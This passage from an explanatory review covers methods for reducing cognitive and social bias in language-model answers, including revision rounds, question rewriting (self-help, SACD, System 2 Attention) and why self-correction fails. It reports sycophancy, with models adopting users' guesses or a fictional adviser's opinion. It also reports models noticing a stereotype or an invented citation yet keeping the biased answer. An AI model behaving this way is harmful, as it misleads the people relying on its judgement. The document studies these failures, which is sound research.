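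"Unknown" was always the right answer, so a model that merely became more reluctant to commit itself would also have made these gains. With a one-sentence instruction to avoid stereotypes and no written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini reached 91.1 per cent in a single call, slightly more than it achieved by reviewing its own answers without that instruction.

Testing in advance is a safer way to choose the number of rounds. On a verifiable task, the tester needs a sample of questions with known answers and should stop at the first round that turns at least as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On a judgement task, the tester can run the control and treatment prompts through the same rounds and record both averages after each round.

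| Round | Control mean | Treatment mean | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5.2 | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

Here the first revision removes some of the bias, the second removes no more, and the third lowers both budgets without bringing them closer together. The tester should choose one round and confirm its result on new scenarios, because luck alone will make the best of several rounds look better than it is.

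In actual use there is no control answer to compare with, so the number of rounds should stay fixed at what the test supported. Without a test, one round is a sensible maximum. An unchanged answer is a good reason to stop early and save a call, but not a reason to trust the answer. If the model returns to an answer it had already dropped, its answer is unstable, and several fresh answers to the original question will be more informative than another round. Fresh answers will not remove a bias that the question itself causes.

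The clearest sign that another round does harm is that the model abandons a right answer it had already reached. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls this answer drift and defines it within a single stretch of reasoning, as a correct intermediate answer followed by a wrong final one. A tester who knows the right answer can check for the same pattern across rounds. On a judgement task, the warning signs are that control answers change and that the model keeps raising its score for its own work while an independent reviewer's score stays the same.

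## Rewriting the question in rounds before answering

A model can also rewrite a question before answering it, to remove whatever might bias the answer. In the main experiments, this worked better than warning the model about bias or having it revise its answer, and most of the gain came from the first rewrite. But those experiments used older models, and in the largest one the bias came from sentences deliberately added to the question, which an editor could simply delete.

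### A single rewrite

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, introduced the simplest version, self-help. In the first call, the model receives the whole prompt with an instruction to rewrite it so that cognitive bias would not affect a reviewer, but no specific bias to look for. In a second call, the model answers the rewritten prompt.

The BiasBuster study tested self-help, in which the model rewrites the question before answering it, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. It used a collection of 13,465 prompts about university admissions. In the framing test, the model read an applicant's profile and learned that the programme admits about 30 applicants in 100. One version then asked whether it would admit the applicant, and the other asked whether it would reject the applicant. GPT-4 admitted 37.5 per cent of applicants in the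 first version and 78 per cent in the second. A general warning about cognitive bias widened this gap from 40.5 points to 47. With self-help, GPT-4 admitted 27 per cent in one version and 28 per cent in the other.

In a published example, GPT-4 replaced the question about admitting the applicant with "What is your decision for this applicant?" If it rewrites the question about rejecting the applicant similarly, the two versions become almost identical. This frame was easy to remove because it lay in a single verb and a neutral wording was available, which is not true of a surgeon's success rate. The result shows only that GPT-4 became consistent. Its admission rate fell in both versions, and without its answers to a neutral question, we cannot tell whether an admission rate of 27 per cent was too strict.

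How well self-help works depends on how well the model edits the prompt. In a test of social bias, the prompts asked whether a student was good at maths. GPT-4 removed every mention of gender from them. GPT-3.5 left most mentions in place, and the gap between its judgements of women and men grew from 8.5 to 15 points.

A model that rewrites prompts well can also remove too much. In one rewrite, GPT-4 removed the applicant's gender, as intended, but also her home country. Another prompt asked a professor to choose a student for a lab and mentioned that Student A already worked there. GPT-4 deleted that fact to prevent status quo bias, although a professor might reasonably want to consider it.

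### Repairing the question or the answer

One of the biases in BiasBuster did not come from the question at all. The model judged a series of students in one conversation, and its earlier decisions, which stayed in the context, could influence the later ones. No sentence in the question was at fault, so Echterhoff and colleagues had the model repair its answers instead. They showed it all the students and all its decisions, and asked it to change any that might be biased. GPT-3.5 changed 5 per cent of its decisions and GPT-4 changed 17.5 per cent, while the two Llama models changed 40 and 52 per cent. Echterhoff and colleagues take the Llama figures as a sign of severe inconsistency. (Judging each student in a separate conversation would have avoided the problem, because the model would have had no earlier decisions to see.)

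When a model removes the source of bias from a question, it doesn't have to judge how far the bias moved the answer, which is the hardest part of correcting an answer. It can delete the mention of 87 per cent from the marketing manager's question without working out that the budget would otherwise have been 42 per cent. However, if it wrongly removes something from the question, the later call that answers it can't recover what was lost.

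This advantage shrinks if the original question stays in the prompt. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) tested an earlier form of rewriting on 200 trivia prompts in which the user also gave a tentative opinion about the answer. One user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and guessed Johnny Depp. Llama 2 70B agreed and invented details about Depp's role in the band. When the model first extracted the question without the opinion, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

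| What Llama 2 70B received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| The original and the rewritten question together | 74.5% |
| Only the rewritten question, with the same instruction | 80.3% |
| The question as it was before the opinion was added | 82.0% |

The opinions caused a 19.2-point drop, and rewriting the question recovered 17.5 of those points. The rewrite recovered only 11.7 points when the prompt also included the original question. Similarly, the models Christian and Mazor tested gave answers that differed from the blinded answer when the original question stayed in the conversation.

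### SACD on one prompt

Lyu and colleagues designed self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD) for prompts that contain several biases at once. In one of their examples, the model classifies a sentence about the economy as expansionary or contractionary. The sentence warns that large trade deficits could eventually disrupt prices, interest rates and exchange rates, and it is labelled "contractionary" in the answer key. Four sentences planted in the prompt favour "expansionary". One says that the answer to 70 per cent of the questions is "expansionary", two say that wrongly answering "contractionary" will be severely punished while wrongly answering "expansionary" will not be punished, and the last says that most people think the answer is "expansionary".

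SACD handles such a prompt as follows:

1. **Detection.** The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides for each one whether it may contain a cognitive bias. Here it should flag the four planted sentences and leave the request and the sentence about trade deficits alone.
2. **Naming.** A second call asks which biases the flagged sentences contain and why. The right answers are availability bias, loss aversion and bandwagon bias.
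3. **Rewriting.** A third call uses this analysis to rewrite the prompt so that it would not bias a human reader, while keeping the task.
4. **Repetition.** The rewritten prompt goes back to the first step. If the sentence about what most people think has survived, the model has another chance to flag it.
5. **Answering.** Once the model finds no more biased sentences, a new call answers the latest version of the prompt.

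In the published example, the final prompt contains only the request and the sentence about trade deficits, and the model answers correctly. When self-help rewrote the same original prompt, it removed the 70 per cent figure but kept the majority opinion, and it turned the threat into a request to classify the sentence "without fear of punishment". The model then chose the wrong answer. A rewrite that tells the model to disregard a threat or a number still mentions it, so it is more like warning the model about the bias than removing the source.

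If SACD rewrites a prompt twice, it needs eight calls for one answer, compared with two for self-help.

### Accuracy with several biases at once

Lyu and colleagues tested SACD on questions about finance, medicine and law. The next table gives accuracy on the finance questions when each prompt contained several planted biases. Reflexion revises the answer instead of the question.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
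|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single pass | 1.6% | 19% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| Warning | 6.2% | 50% | 83.8% | 71.2% |
| Reflexion | 1.0% | 49% | 67.0% | 63.4% |
| Self-help | 45.6% | 88% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| SACD | 84.8% | 96% | 89.8% | 83.2% |

Each question had two options, so random guessing would get about half of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 1.6 per cent because it nearly always followed the planted sentences. Reversing its answers would have given about 98 per cent, which is higher than SACD's score.

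With self-help, GPT-3.5 could often remove a biasing sentence when asked to edit the question, but it followed the same kind of sentence when asked to answer, even after a warning. This difference is the most useful result for anyone hoping to do without a procedure, because it shows that the model's failure in a single pass was not simply an inability to recognise such sentences.

Revising the answer sometimes helped. Reflexion raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 19 to 49 per cent, about as much as the warning did. Across the four models and three subjects, Reflexion scored higher than a single pass in seven of the twelve comparisons with several biases and lower in five, though some differences were tiny. Lyu and colleagues argue that Reflexion often amplifies bias because the model's feedback is also biased. That fits GPT-3.5's results on the legal questions, where accuracy fell from 21.8 to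 2.8 per cent, but not GPT-4o's, where it rose from 9 to 42 per cent.

SACD beat self-help in all twelve comparisons, by between 1 and 66 points. The largest gap was on GPT-3.5's legal questions, where self-help scored 12.4 per cent, lower than with no remedy. With GPT-4o, SACD led by 8 points in finance, 11 in medicine and 9 in law. These GPT-4o figures are uncertain because Lyu and colleagues gave it only 100 questions per setting and the other models 500. For the finance questions, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 80 to 93 per cent for self-help and from about 90 to 98 per cent for SACD. When a prompt contained only one bias, the two methods were never more than 2 points apart in GPT-4o, so a capable model may gain nothing from the loop on such prompts.

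### What the repetition added

Lyu and colleagues measured GPT-3.5's accuracy after each of three rounds of rewriting. Accuracy rose by a total of 35.9 points in finance, 50.7 in medicine and 28.8 in law. The first round accounted for 26.9, 43.9 and 26.1 of those points respectively, or between 75 and 91 per cent of the improvement.

These figures are averages over four settings, three with a single bias and one with several. Repetition should matter most in the setting with several biases, because a rewrite can remove one bias and miss another. The averages therefore probably understate how much the later rounds helped on the hardest prompts. If the entire 9-point gain in finance after the first round came from prompts with several biases, accuracy on those prompts rose by 36 points.

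Lyu and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. The next table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on prompts with several biases.

| Steps used | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite once | 45.6% | 51.6% | 12.4% |
| Name the biases, rewrite once | 64.8% | 35.0% | 43.2% |
| Detect, rewrite, repeat | 69.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Detect, name, rewrite, repeat | 84.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

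Accuracy in the second row is 20 points lower than in the last row for finance and about 35 points lower for medicine and law. The version in the second row lacks both the repetition and the sentence-by-sentence search for biases. Lyu and colleagues removed them together because detection decides whether another round is needed. The lost accuracy could come from either change, so it can't be attributed to the lack of repetition alone.

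The results after the first round help to separate them. By then, SACD has detected and named the biases and rewritten the prompt once, so it differs from the version in the second row only in the detection step. The third column below shows the plain accuracy plus the first-round gains. All figures are averages over the four settings.

| Subject | Plain single pass | One rewrite, no detection | One rewrite after detection | All rounds |
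|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.4% | 81.4% | 76.3% | 85.3% |
| Medicine | 26.9% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Law | 55.8% | 72.4% | 81.9% | 84.6% |

By this measure, detection added 9.5 points in law and the later rounds only 2.7. In medicine the two added similar amounts, 7.7 and 6.8 points. In finance, detection lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in the first round, and the later rounds added 9. A likely reason for the drop is that a detector can miss a biased sentence, and SACD stops as soon as the model detects no bias, whereas a version without detection always rewrites the prompt. Lyu and colleagues suggest another reason, that poor detection leads to unnecessary edits.

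The legal results also limit how much repetition can have helped on prompts with several biases. A 2.7-point rise in average accuracy across four settings means a rise of at most 10.8 points in any one of them, unless accuracy fell in the others. Removing both detection and repetition lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on prompts with several biases, so most of that loss must come from the missing detection step.

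A cleaner test would repeat self-help as many times as SACD repeats its rewrite, without detecting or naming biases. Echterhoff and colleagues had already suggested using self-help repeatedly to remove several biases. Another useful test would compare SACD with a single rewrite that uses a better instruction, such as "check every sentence and delete any that would not help an expert to answer." If the single rewrite matched SACD, the benefit would come from the instruction, and a user could make several fewer calls per question.

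### When the deleted sentence is evidence

In Lyu and colleagues' prompts, the planted sentences all favour the wrong answer, so deleting them can only help. In real decisions, deleting a similar sentence can remove information the model needs. For example, if most specialists who have seen an X-ray think it shows a fracture, their opinion is good evidence of one.

Even in the example about trade deficits, the majority's opinion should be some evidence of the correct label, because human annotators decided whether each sentence in the data set was "hawkish" (favoring tighter monetary policy) or "dovish" (favoring looser policy). If most people put a sentence in one category, the annotators probably did too. The claim about the majority is misleading only because the researchers made it false.

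Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia prompts are a fairer test because some of the users' guesses were right. When the prompt included the guess and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way, Llama 2 was correct 92 per cent of the time if the guess was right and 38 per cent if it was wrong. Its accuracy was 82 per cent without any guess, and about the same when the question was rewritten to remove the guess, whether that guess was right or wrong.

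Whether deleting the guess helps therefore depends on how often the user is right. If rewriting gives 82 per cent in both cases, keeping the guess is better only when more than about 81 per cent of guesses are correct. Few users who describe themselves as "really not sure" will be right that often, but a panel of specialists might. SACD has no step for judging a source's reliability. Its detection prompt checks only whether a sentence may contain a cognitive bias, and an accurate report of expert opinion may look just like a bandwagon sentence.

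Rewriting can also make answers more neutral than they would have been without the added bias. In another of Weston and Sukhbaatar's experiments, Llama 2 commented on an argument after the user had made a remark such as "I like this argument." GPT-4 rated the tone of the comments, and the researchers scored the ratings from 0 (strongly positive or negative) to 5 (neutral). The average was 2.23 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it and 3.82 after rewriting. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that the rewrite also removed persuasive wording from the argument itself. That may be welcome in a summary, but a person who wants to know whether an argument is good needs the model to read it as written.

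Lyu and colleagues report no results for the questions without planted sentences, so it is unclear how close SACD came to the models' normal accuracy, or how often it would damage a question that had nothing wrong with it. To find out, a tester should run the control prompts through the same loop and count how many the model edits.

### Later models and other repairs

Newer models make fewer errors for such a loop to correct, at least when they face one misleading cue at a time. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. When the prompt included a cue about majority opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.4 per cent of the time without any debiasing. On Lyu and colleagues' finance questions, GPT-3.5 was right 46.8 per cent of the time with a bandwagon sentence in the prompt, and GPT-4o 87 per cent. The tasks are too different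 for a direct comparison, but debiasing can add at most 4.6 points to Opus's score.

Yin and colleagues had the model revise its answer instead of rewriting the question. The model checked its first judgement for a bias the researchers named, then reconsidered. This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, and raised Opus to 97.4 per cent on the majority cue. When the researchers asked only about "any systematic bias", without naming one, Opus stayed at 95.4 per cent. In real use, somebody would have to suspect the right bias before they could name it.

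Revision worked less well when the wrong response contained invented academic citations. It corrected 28 of Opus's 106 wrong choices, while a warning before the first judgement corrected 62. During revision, Opus usually recognised that a citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still judged its own choice unbiased. The model could identify the misleading material without undoing its effect, a problem that repairing the question avoids.

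Guided revision has also worked well on social bias. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) gave models short procedures from research on prejudice, such as recognising a stereotype, reflecting on why it may be wrong and replacing it. On each of three models, the two best methods had the model apply such a procedure to its own first answer. Stereotypes come largely from training, so rewriting the question may not affect them.

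*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested remedies for sycophancy, a bias triggered by the user's stated opinion. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to debatable statements such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Turning the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. (*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such an instruction made some models more sycophantic.) On the statistical scale Dubois and colleagues used, where lower means less sycophantic, the average was 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 with the instruction. It was 0.16 when the model rewrote the statement and answered in the same call, and −0.55 when a separate call did the rewriting. The prompt was rewritten only once, so separating the two steps helped here even without repetition.

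Adding to the question may work as well as deleting from it. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, tested six inexpensive models on pairs of software decisions that differed only in a biasing cue, such as a mention of an earlier success. Without any debiasing, the models changed their choice in 12.9 per cent of pairs. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16.1 per cent, while combining two kinds of warning lowered it to 8.3 per cent.

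Sovrano and colleagues got the best results by having the model first state the engineering practices that applied to the decision, then use them to justify its choice. Together with a warning, this lowered the rate to 6.3 per cent, about half the original figure, even though the cues stayed in the prompt. The model did all of this in a single call, with no repetition. A version that listed the practices in one call and answered in another was no better overall, at 7.5 per cent.

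The method failed to reduce hindsight bias and sometimes made it worse. When the prompt revealed how a decision had turned out, the model could list practices that justified the known outcome. The method also needs established practices to draw on. Software engineers have many, but the marketing manager choosing a promotion budget may have none that point to a particular figure.

Results on that kind of decision are less encouraging. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Malberg and colleagues' managerial scenarios to measure how often three models gave the same answer to the treatment prompt as to the control. Adding debiasing text to the prompt lowered that rate by 4.4 percentage points, though it greatly reduced a different bias, the tendency to pick whichever option comes first. *CogBias* added guidance to the prompts without rewriting them, so its result is not direct evidence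 against SACD. The same pairs of prompts would be a good test of SACD, because a successful rewrite should turn the treatment prompt back into something close to the control.

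## Why self-correction fails on judgement tasks

Self-correction can fail in several ways that all produce the same bias score. If the marketing manager's budget is still 58 per cent after a revision, the model may have failed to identify the mention of 87 per cent, or it may have identified it and kept the same answer. These failures need different remedies, but they are harder to tell apart on a judgement task than on a puzzle, because nothing in the question shows whether the new answer is right.

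Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, factual questions and social bias. The experiments show certain failures on those tasks, but we are inferring that the same failures stop a model from correcting an anchored budget.

### The model misses errors in its own text

Language models often overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by placing the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the error only in the user's message, it evidently has the knowledge needed to correct its own answer.

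Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 20 per cent after its own, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 per cent.

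Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12 per cent of planted errors without the word and 87 per cent with it, about as many as with reasoning on (84 per cent). Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. A typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while one written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so this cause is less likely to apply to a current model that reasons before it answers.

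The headline figure overstates how often the problem matters in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui put models' own errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest. Every item in the main tests also contained an error, so the results do not show how many right answers models would change after "Wait".

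Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The repetition significantly raised the share of replies that explicitly rejected the step in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share rose from 16.7 to 70 per cent when the step appeared as a memory. General distrust did not help. A reminder that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the share to 3.3 per cent, and an instruction to restate the intermediate results and verify them raised it only to 23.3 per cent, or two more problems out of 30. (The reduction in anchoring that Kraishan got from having models restate numbers was similarly small.)

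Explicitly rejecting the wrong step hardly changed final accuracy, however, because the models had often recalculated the right result without mentioning that step. A tester who reads only the critique may therefore conclude that a model missed an error that it had silently corrected.

In a bias test, this failure shows up as a critique that never mentions the 87 per cent and a bias score that does not change. The tester can then give the question and the answer to a fresh call, describe the answer as a colleague's and ask for any errors. If the new critique mentions the number, a separate reviewer is worth trying. If it does not, the model probably does not treat the number as an error, and a program or a person will have to remove it. This second result may well be common with anchoring because, unlike a wrong sum, an anchor's influence never appears in the text as a statement that the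 model can reject.

### The model notices the bias but keeps its answer

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, studied social bias by forcing models to start their reasoning with a stereotype. In one example, the model compared two candidates for chief executive: Alex, an "ambitious" man, and Taylor, a "supportive" woman. Its reasoning had to begin with the idea that the job requires dominance, which favours the male candidate. The model then suggested that Taylor would make a better secretary, and chose Alex.

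Words that can signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "but", appeared in 11.8 to 32.6 per cent of the continuations. Accuracy stayed low even in those cases, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the stereotype and then justified it. The count is a rough measure of recognition, since "but" has many other uses. They attribute the failure to a model's tendency to make each new step fit the steps before it. This is plausible, but the model may also have taken the forced opening as a position it was supposed to defend.

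Revising the finished answer made the results worse. The next table shows average scores on eight tests with no planted stereotype. Six of the tests measure social bias and two measure general reasoning.

| Model | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 42.8 |

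On one bias test, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 72.4 to 20.6. There were exceptions, such as Llama's rise from 33.5 to 57.8 on another test. Scores on the mathematics and science questions fell for all four models, so some of the decline was unrelated to bias.

These are small models, and stereotyped reasoning explains only part of their errors. Qwen3-8B answered 89 of 1,000 questions about stereotypes incorrectly when nobody had planted anything, and 26 of those answers included a reasoning step that relied on a stereotype. But larger models also keep answers after noticing faults in them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the bet about giraffes and the invented citations.

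A tester can suspect this failure when the critique correctly identifies the 87 per cent but the control and treatment answers remain as far apart as before. The tester can then delete the text the model identified and put the question to a fresh call that sees none of the earlier reasoning. If the budget returns to the control answer of 42 per cent, the model had identified the cause and failed only to undo its effect. Its critique can then be used to detect the cause, and a separate step can remove it.

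Developers can also train the model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biased reasoning paired with corrected versions, and its average score rose from 77.5 to 81.7. Asking the trained model to correct itself added another 0.4 points, whereas the same request had lowered the score by 13.5 points before training. Most of the benefit therefore came from better first answers, and the main improvement in revision was that it no longer lowered the score.

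### Stronger models may leave more stubborn errors

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but they may be harder to correct. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems and had each model revise its wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate, at 94 per cent against 70 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku and 66 per cent for GPT-3.5, but it corrected the smallest share of its errors, a pattern Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox.

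| Model | Wrong answers | Corrected in one revision | Corrected within three rounds | Expected from three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17% | 20% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 27% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 29% | 61% | 64% |

The result for one revision is weak evidence. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and it would have corrected about 8 at the other two models' combined rate. A difference of three answers could easily be due to chance.

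The three-round result is more convincing, because DeepSeek's 95 per cent interval runs from 8 to 39 per cent, well below those of the other two models. The last column gives the result expected if each round were a new try with the same chance of success as the single revision. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close to that figure, so their extra rounds may have worked just as extra tries. DeepSeek's extra rounds corrected only one more error.

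Li proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors, in understanding the problem or in logic, while weak models make more calculation errors. The evidence for this is thin because the models classified their own errors. In these classifications, 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 37 per cent of Claude's and 22 per cent of DeepSeek's, yet Claude corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5 in one revision. Selection is a simpler explanation, because a model that solves 94 per cent of the problems has only the ones it finds hardest left over, whatever kind of error it makes on them. Having all three models revise their errors on the same problems would help to separate the two explanations.

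Newer results also count against a general rule that self-correction fails. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro corrected a larger share of its errors on the hard reasoning tasks than three of the four other models. *SIRIS* (2026) used a task closer to judgement, asking models whether a recommendation still held when the simulation behind it contained errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were already good at rejecting invalid recommendations, and on review they improved mainly by restoring valid ones they had first abandoned.

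The idea of stubborn errors is still a proposal for cognitive biases. It would fit a model that is confident enough to ignore an irrelevant number but still changes its choice when the question is reworded. Signs of a stubborn error would be a bias score that stays the same through several rounds, or a revision step that helped an older model but does not help its successor. More rounds are then unlikely to help, and the tester should give the model something new, such as the name of the suspected bias or a version of the question without the biasing feature.

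The new information has to be good. In another of Li's tests, each model received a hint about where its error was, based on its own guess. GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26 and Claude's from 43 to 19. (Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.)

### The explanation sounds right but changes nothing

A model's fluent account of a bias is weak evidence that the model has corrected the bias, or even that it judges well. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest wrote about hockey tickets. In the main test, the models had to match each text to a writer's age and gender and state their confidence. Lee then revealed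 the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning.

The study had several versions, with 1,081 sessions in total. The accuracy and confidence figures below are from the version that gave no information about where the texts came from, and the explanations are from three versions.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
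| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more than any other model, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Having more errors to apologise for does not explain the difference, since GPT-4o did about as badly and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. Mentioning stereotyping seems to reflect a model's style more than its judgement. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

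Each session in Lee's study was separate, so nothing a model wrote in one could affect another. The study therefore does not show whether explaining an error helps prevent the next one. Its accuracy figures also apply only to three texts that ran against the stereotype. A model that associates formal writing with older authors might do well on ordinary essays but fail on these.

An instruction before the answer helped some models more. When Lee told the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 matched all 72 texts correctly. The three weakest models did not detectably improve.

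The checking that reasoning models do before they finish can also correct very little. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics and found that over 90 per cent of their reflections confirmed the earlier answer, while in most cases fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Many of the confirmed answers were already right and needed no correction. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that, among failed answers, DeepSeek-R1's checks after a first answer fixed only five, all by correcting the format rather than the reasoning.

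Other apparent improvements can also be misleading. When Jhang had models answer on smaller scales, the models repeated percentages from the prompt much less often, but their probability estimates became less accurate. The smaller scales may simply have made those percentages harder to give as answers.

A tester can check whether an explanation affects bias by running the control and treatment prompts through the same procedure with and without the explanation step. If the bias scores match, the explanation had no measurable effect on bias. Lee suggests giving the model the texts again in a new order after the explanation, in the same conversation. A tester can also check whether a second attempt fails in the same way as the first, a measure used in *Illusions of reflection* (2025).

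### The model changes its answer for the wrong reason

A model may also keep an answer because it is its own, or drop it because somebody disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) demonstrated both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice from another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set both the advice and the accuracy. The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

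Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser offered no opinion. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, with Gemma changing it in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

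Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change that probability theory prescribes. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

which is a drop of 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's reaction to opposing advice was on average 2.58 times as large as it should have been. A reaction of that size would take this model from 80 to about 37 per cent, and it would switch. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, at 1.095 times the prescribed change.

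Gemma even followed advice from an adviser who was right only half the time on two-option questions. Such advice is as uninformative as a random number shown before an estimate. When this adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent.

These experiments show that ownership and disagreement affect a model's answers to factual questions, but the reasons are less certain. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models have a drive for self-consistency and that training on human feedback makes them too deferential. Repeated revision could strengthen a model's attachment to its own answers, since models rated their own translations higher over ten rounds even though the translations did not really improve.

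In a bias test, this failure shows when control answers change about as often as treatment answers, and when the changes depend on how the tester asks for a revision. The tester can first vary whether the earlier answer is visible and then, separately, whether the request expresses doubt. Hiding the earlier answer stops it from influencing the new one, but the 87 per cent is still in the question, so the new answer may be just as biased.

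Review can introduce errors as well as correct them, so judging whether it helps requires counting both. In *SIRIS*, review corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices and introduced 10 new errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of two, although the model's general tendency to accept or reject recommendations had changed a great deal.

### Matching the sign to the cause

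One sign can have more than one cause, so the table gives the most likely cause and a test that could rule it out.

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | State of the evidence | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critique never mentions the biasing feature | The model overlooks faults in its own text | Demonstrated for planted errors, mainly in mathematics and logic | Present the answer as someone else's in a fresh call |
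| The critique names the feature, but the bias score stays the same | The model notices the bias and keeps its answer | Demonstrated for some models; the reason is a proposal | Delete the feature and ask again in a fresh call |
| Extra rounds do nothing, or a step that helped an older model no longer helps | The remaining errors are more stubborn | Proposed, from three older models on mathematics | Compare models on the same items, then supply new information |
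| Explanations improve, but bias scores do not | The explanation has no effect on the judgement | Demonstrated only that good explanations can accompany poor judgements | Compare bias scores with and without the explanation step |
| Control answers change as readily as treatment answers | The model reacts to ownership or disagreement | Demonstrated on factual choices | Hide the first answer, then vary only the tone of the request |
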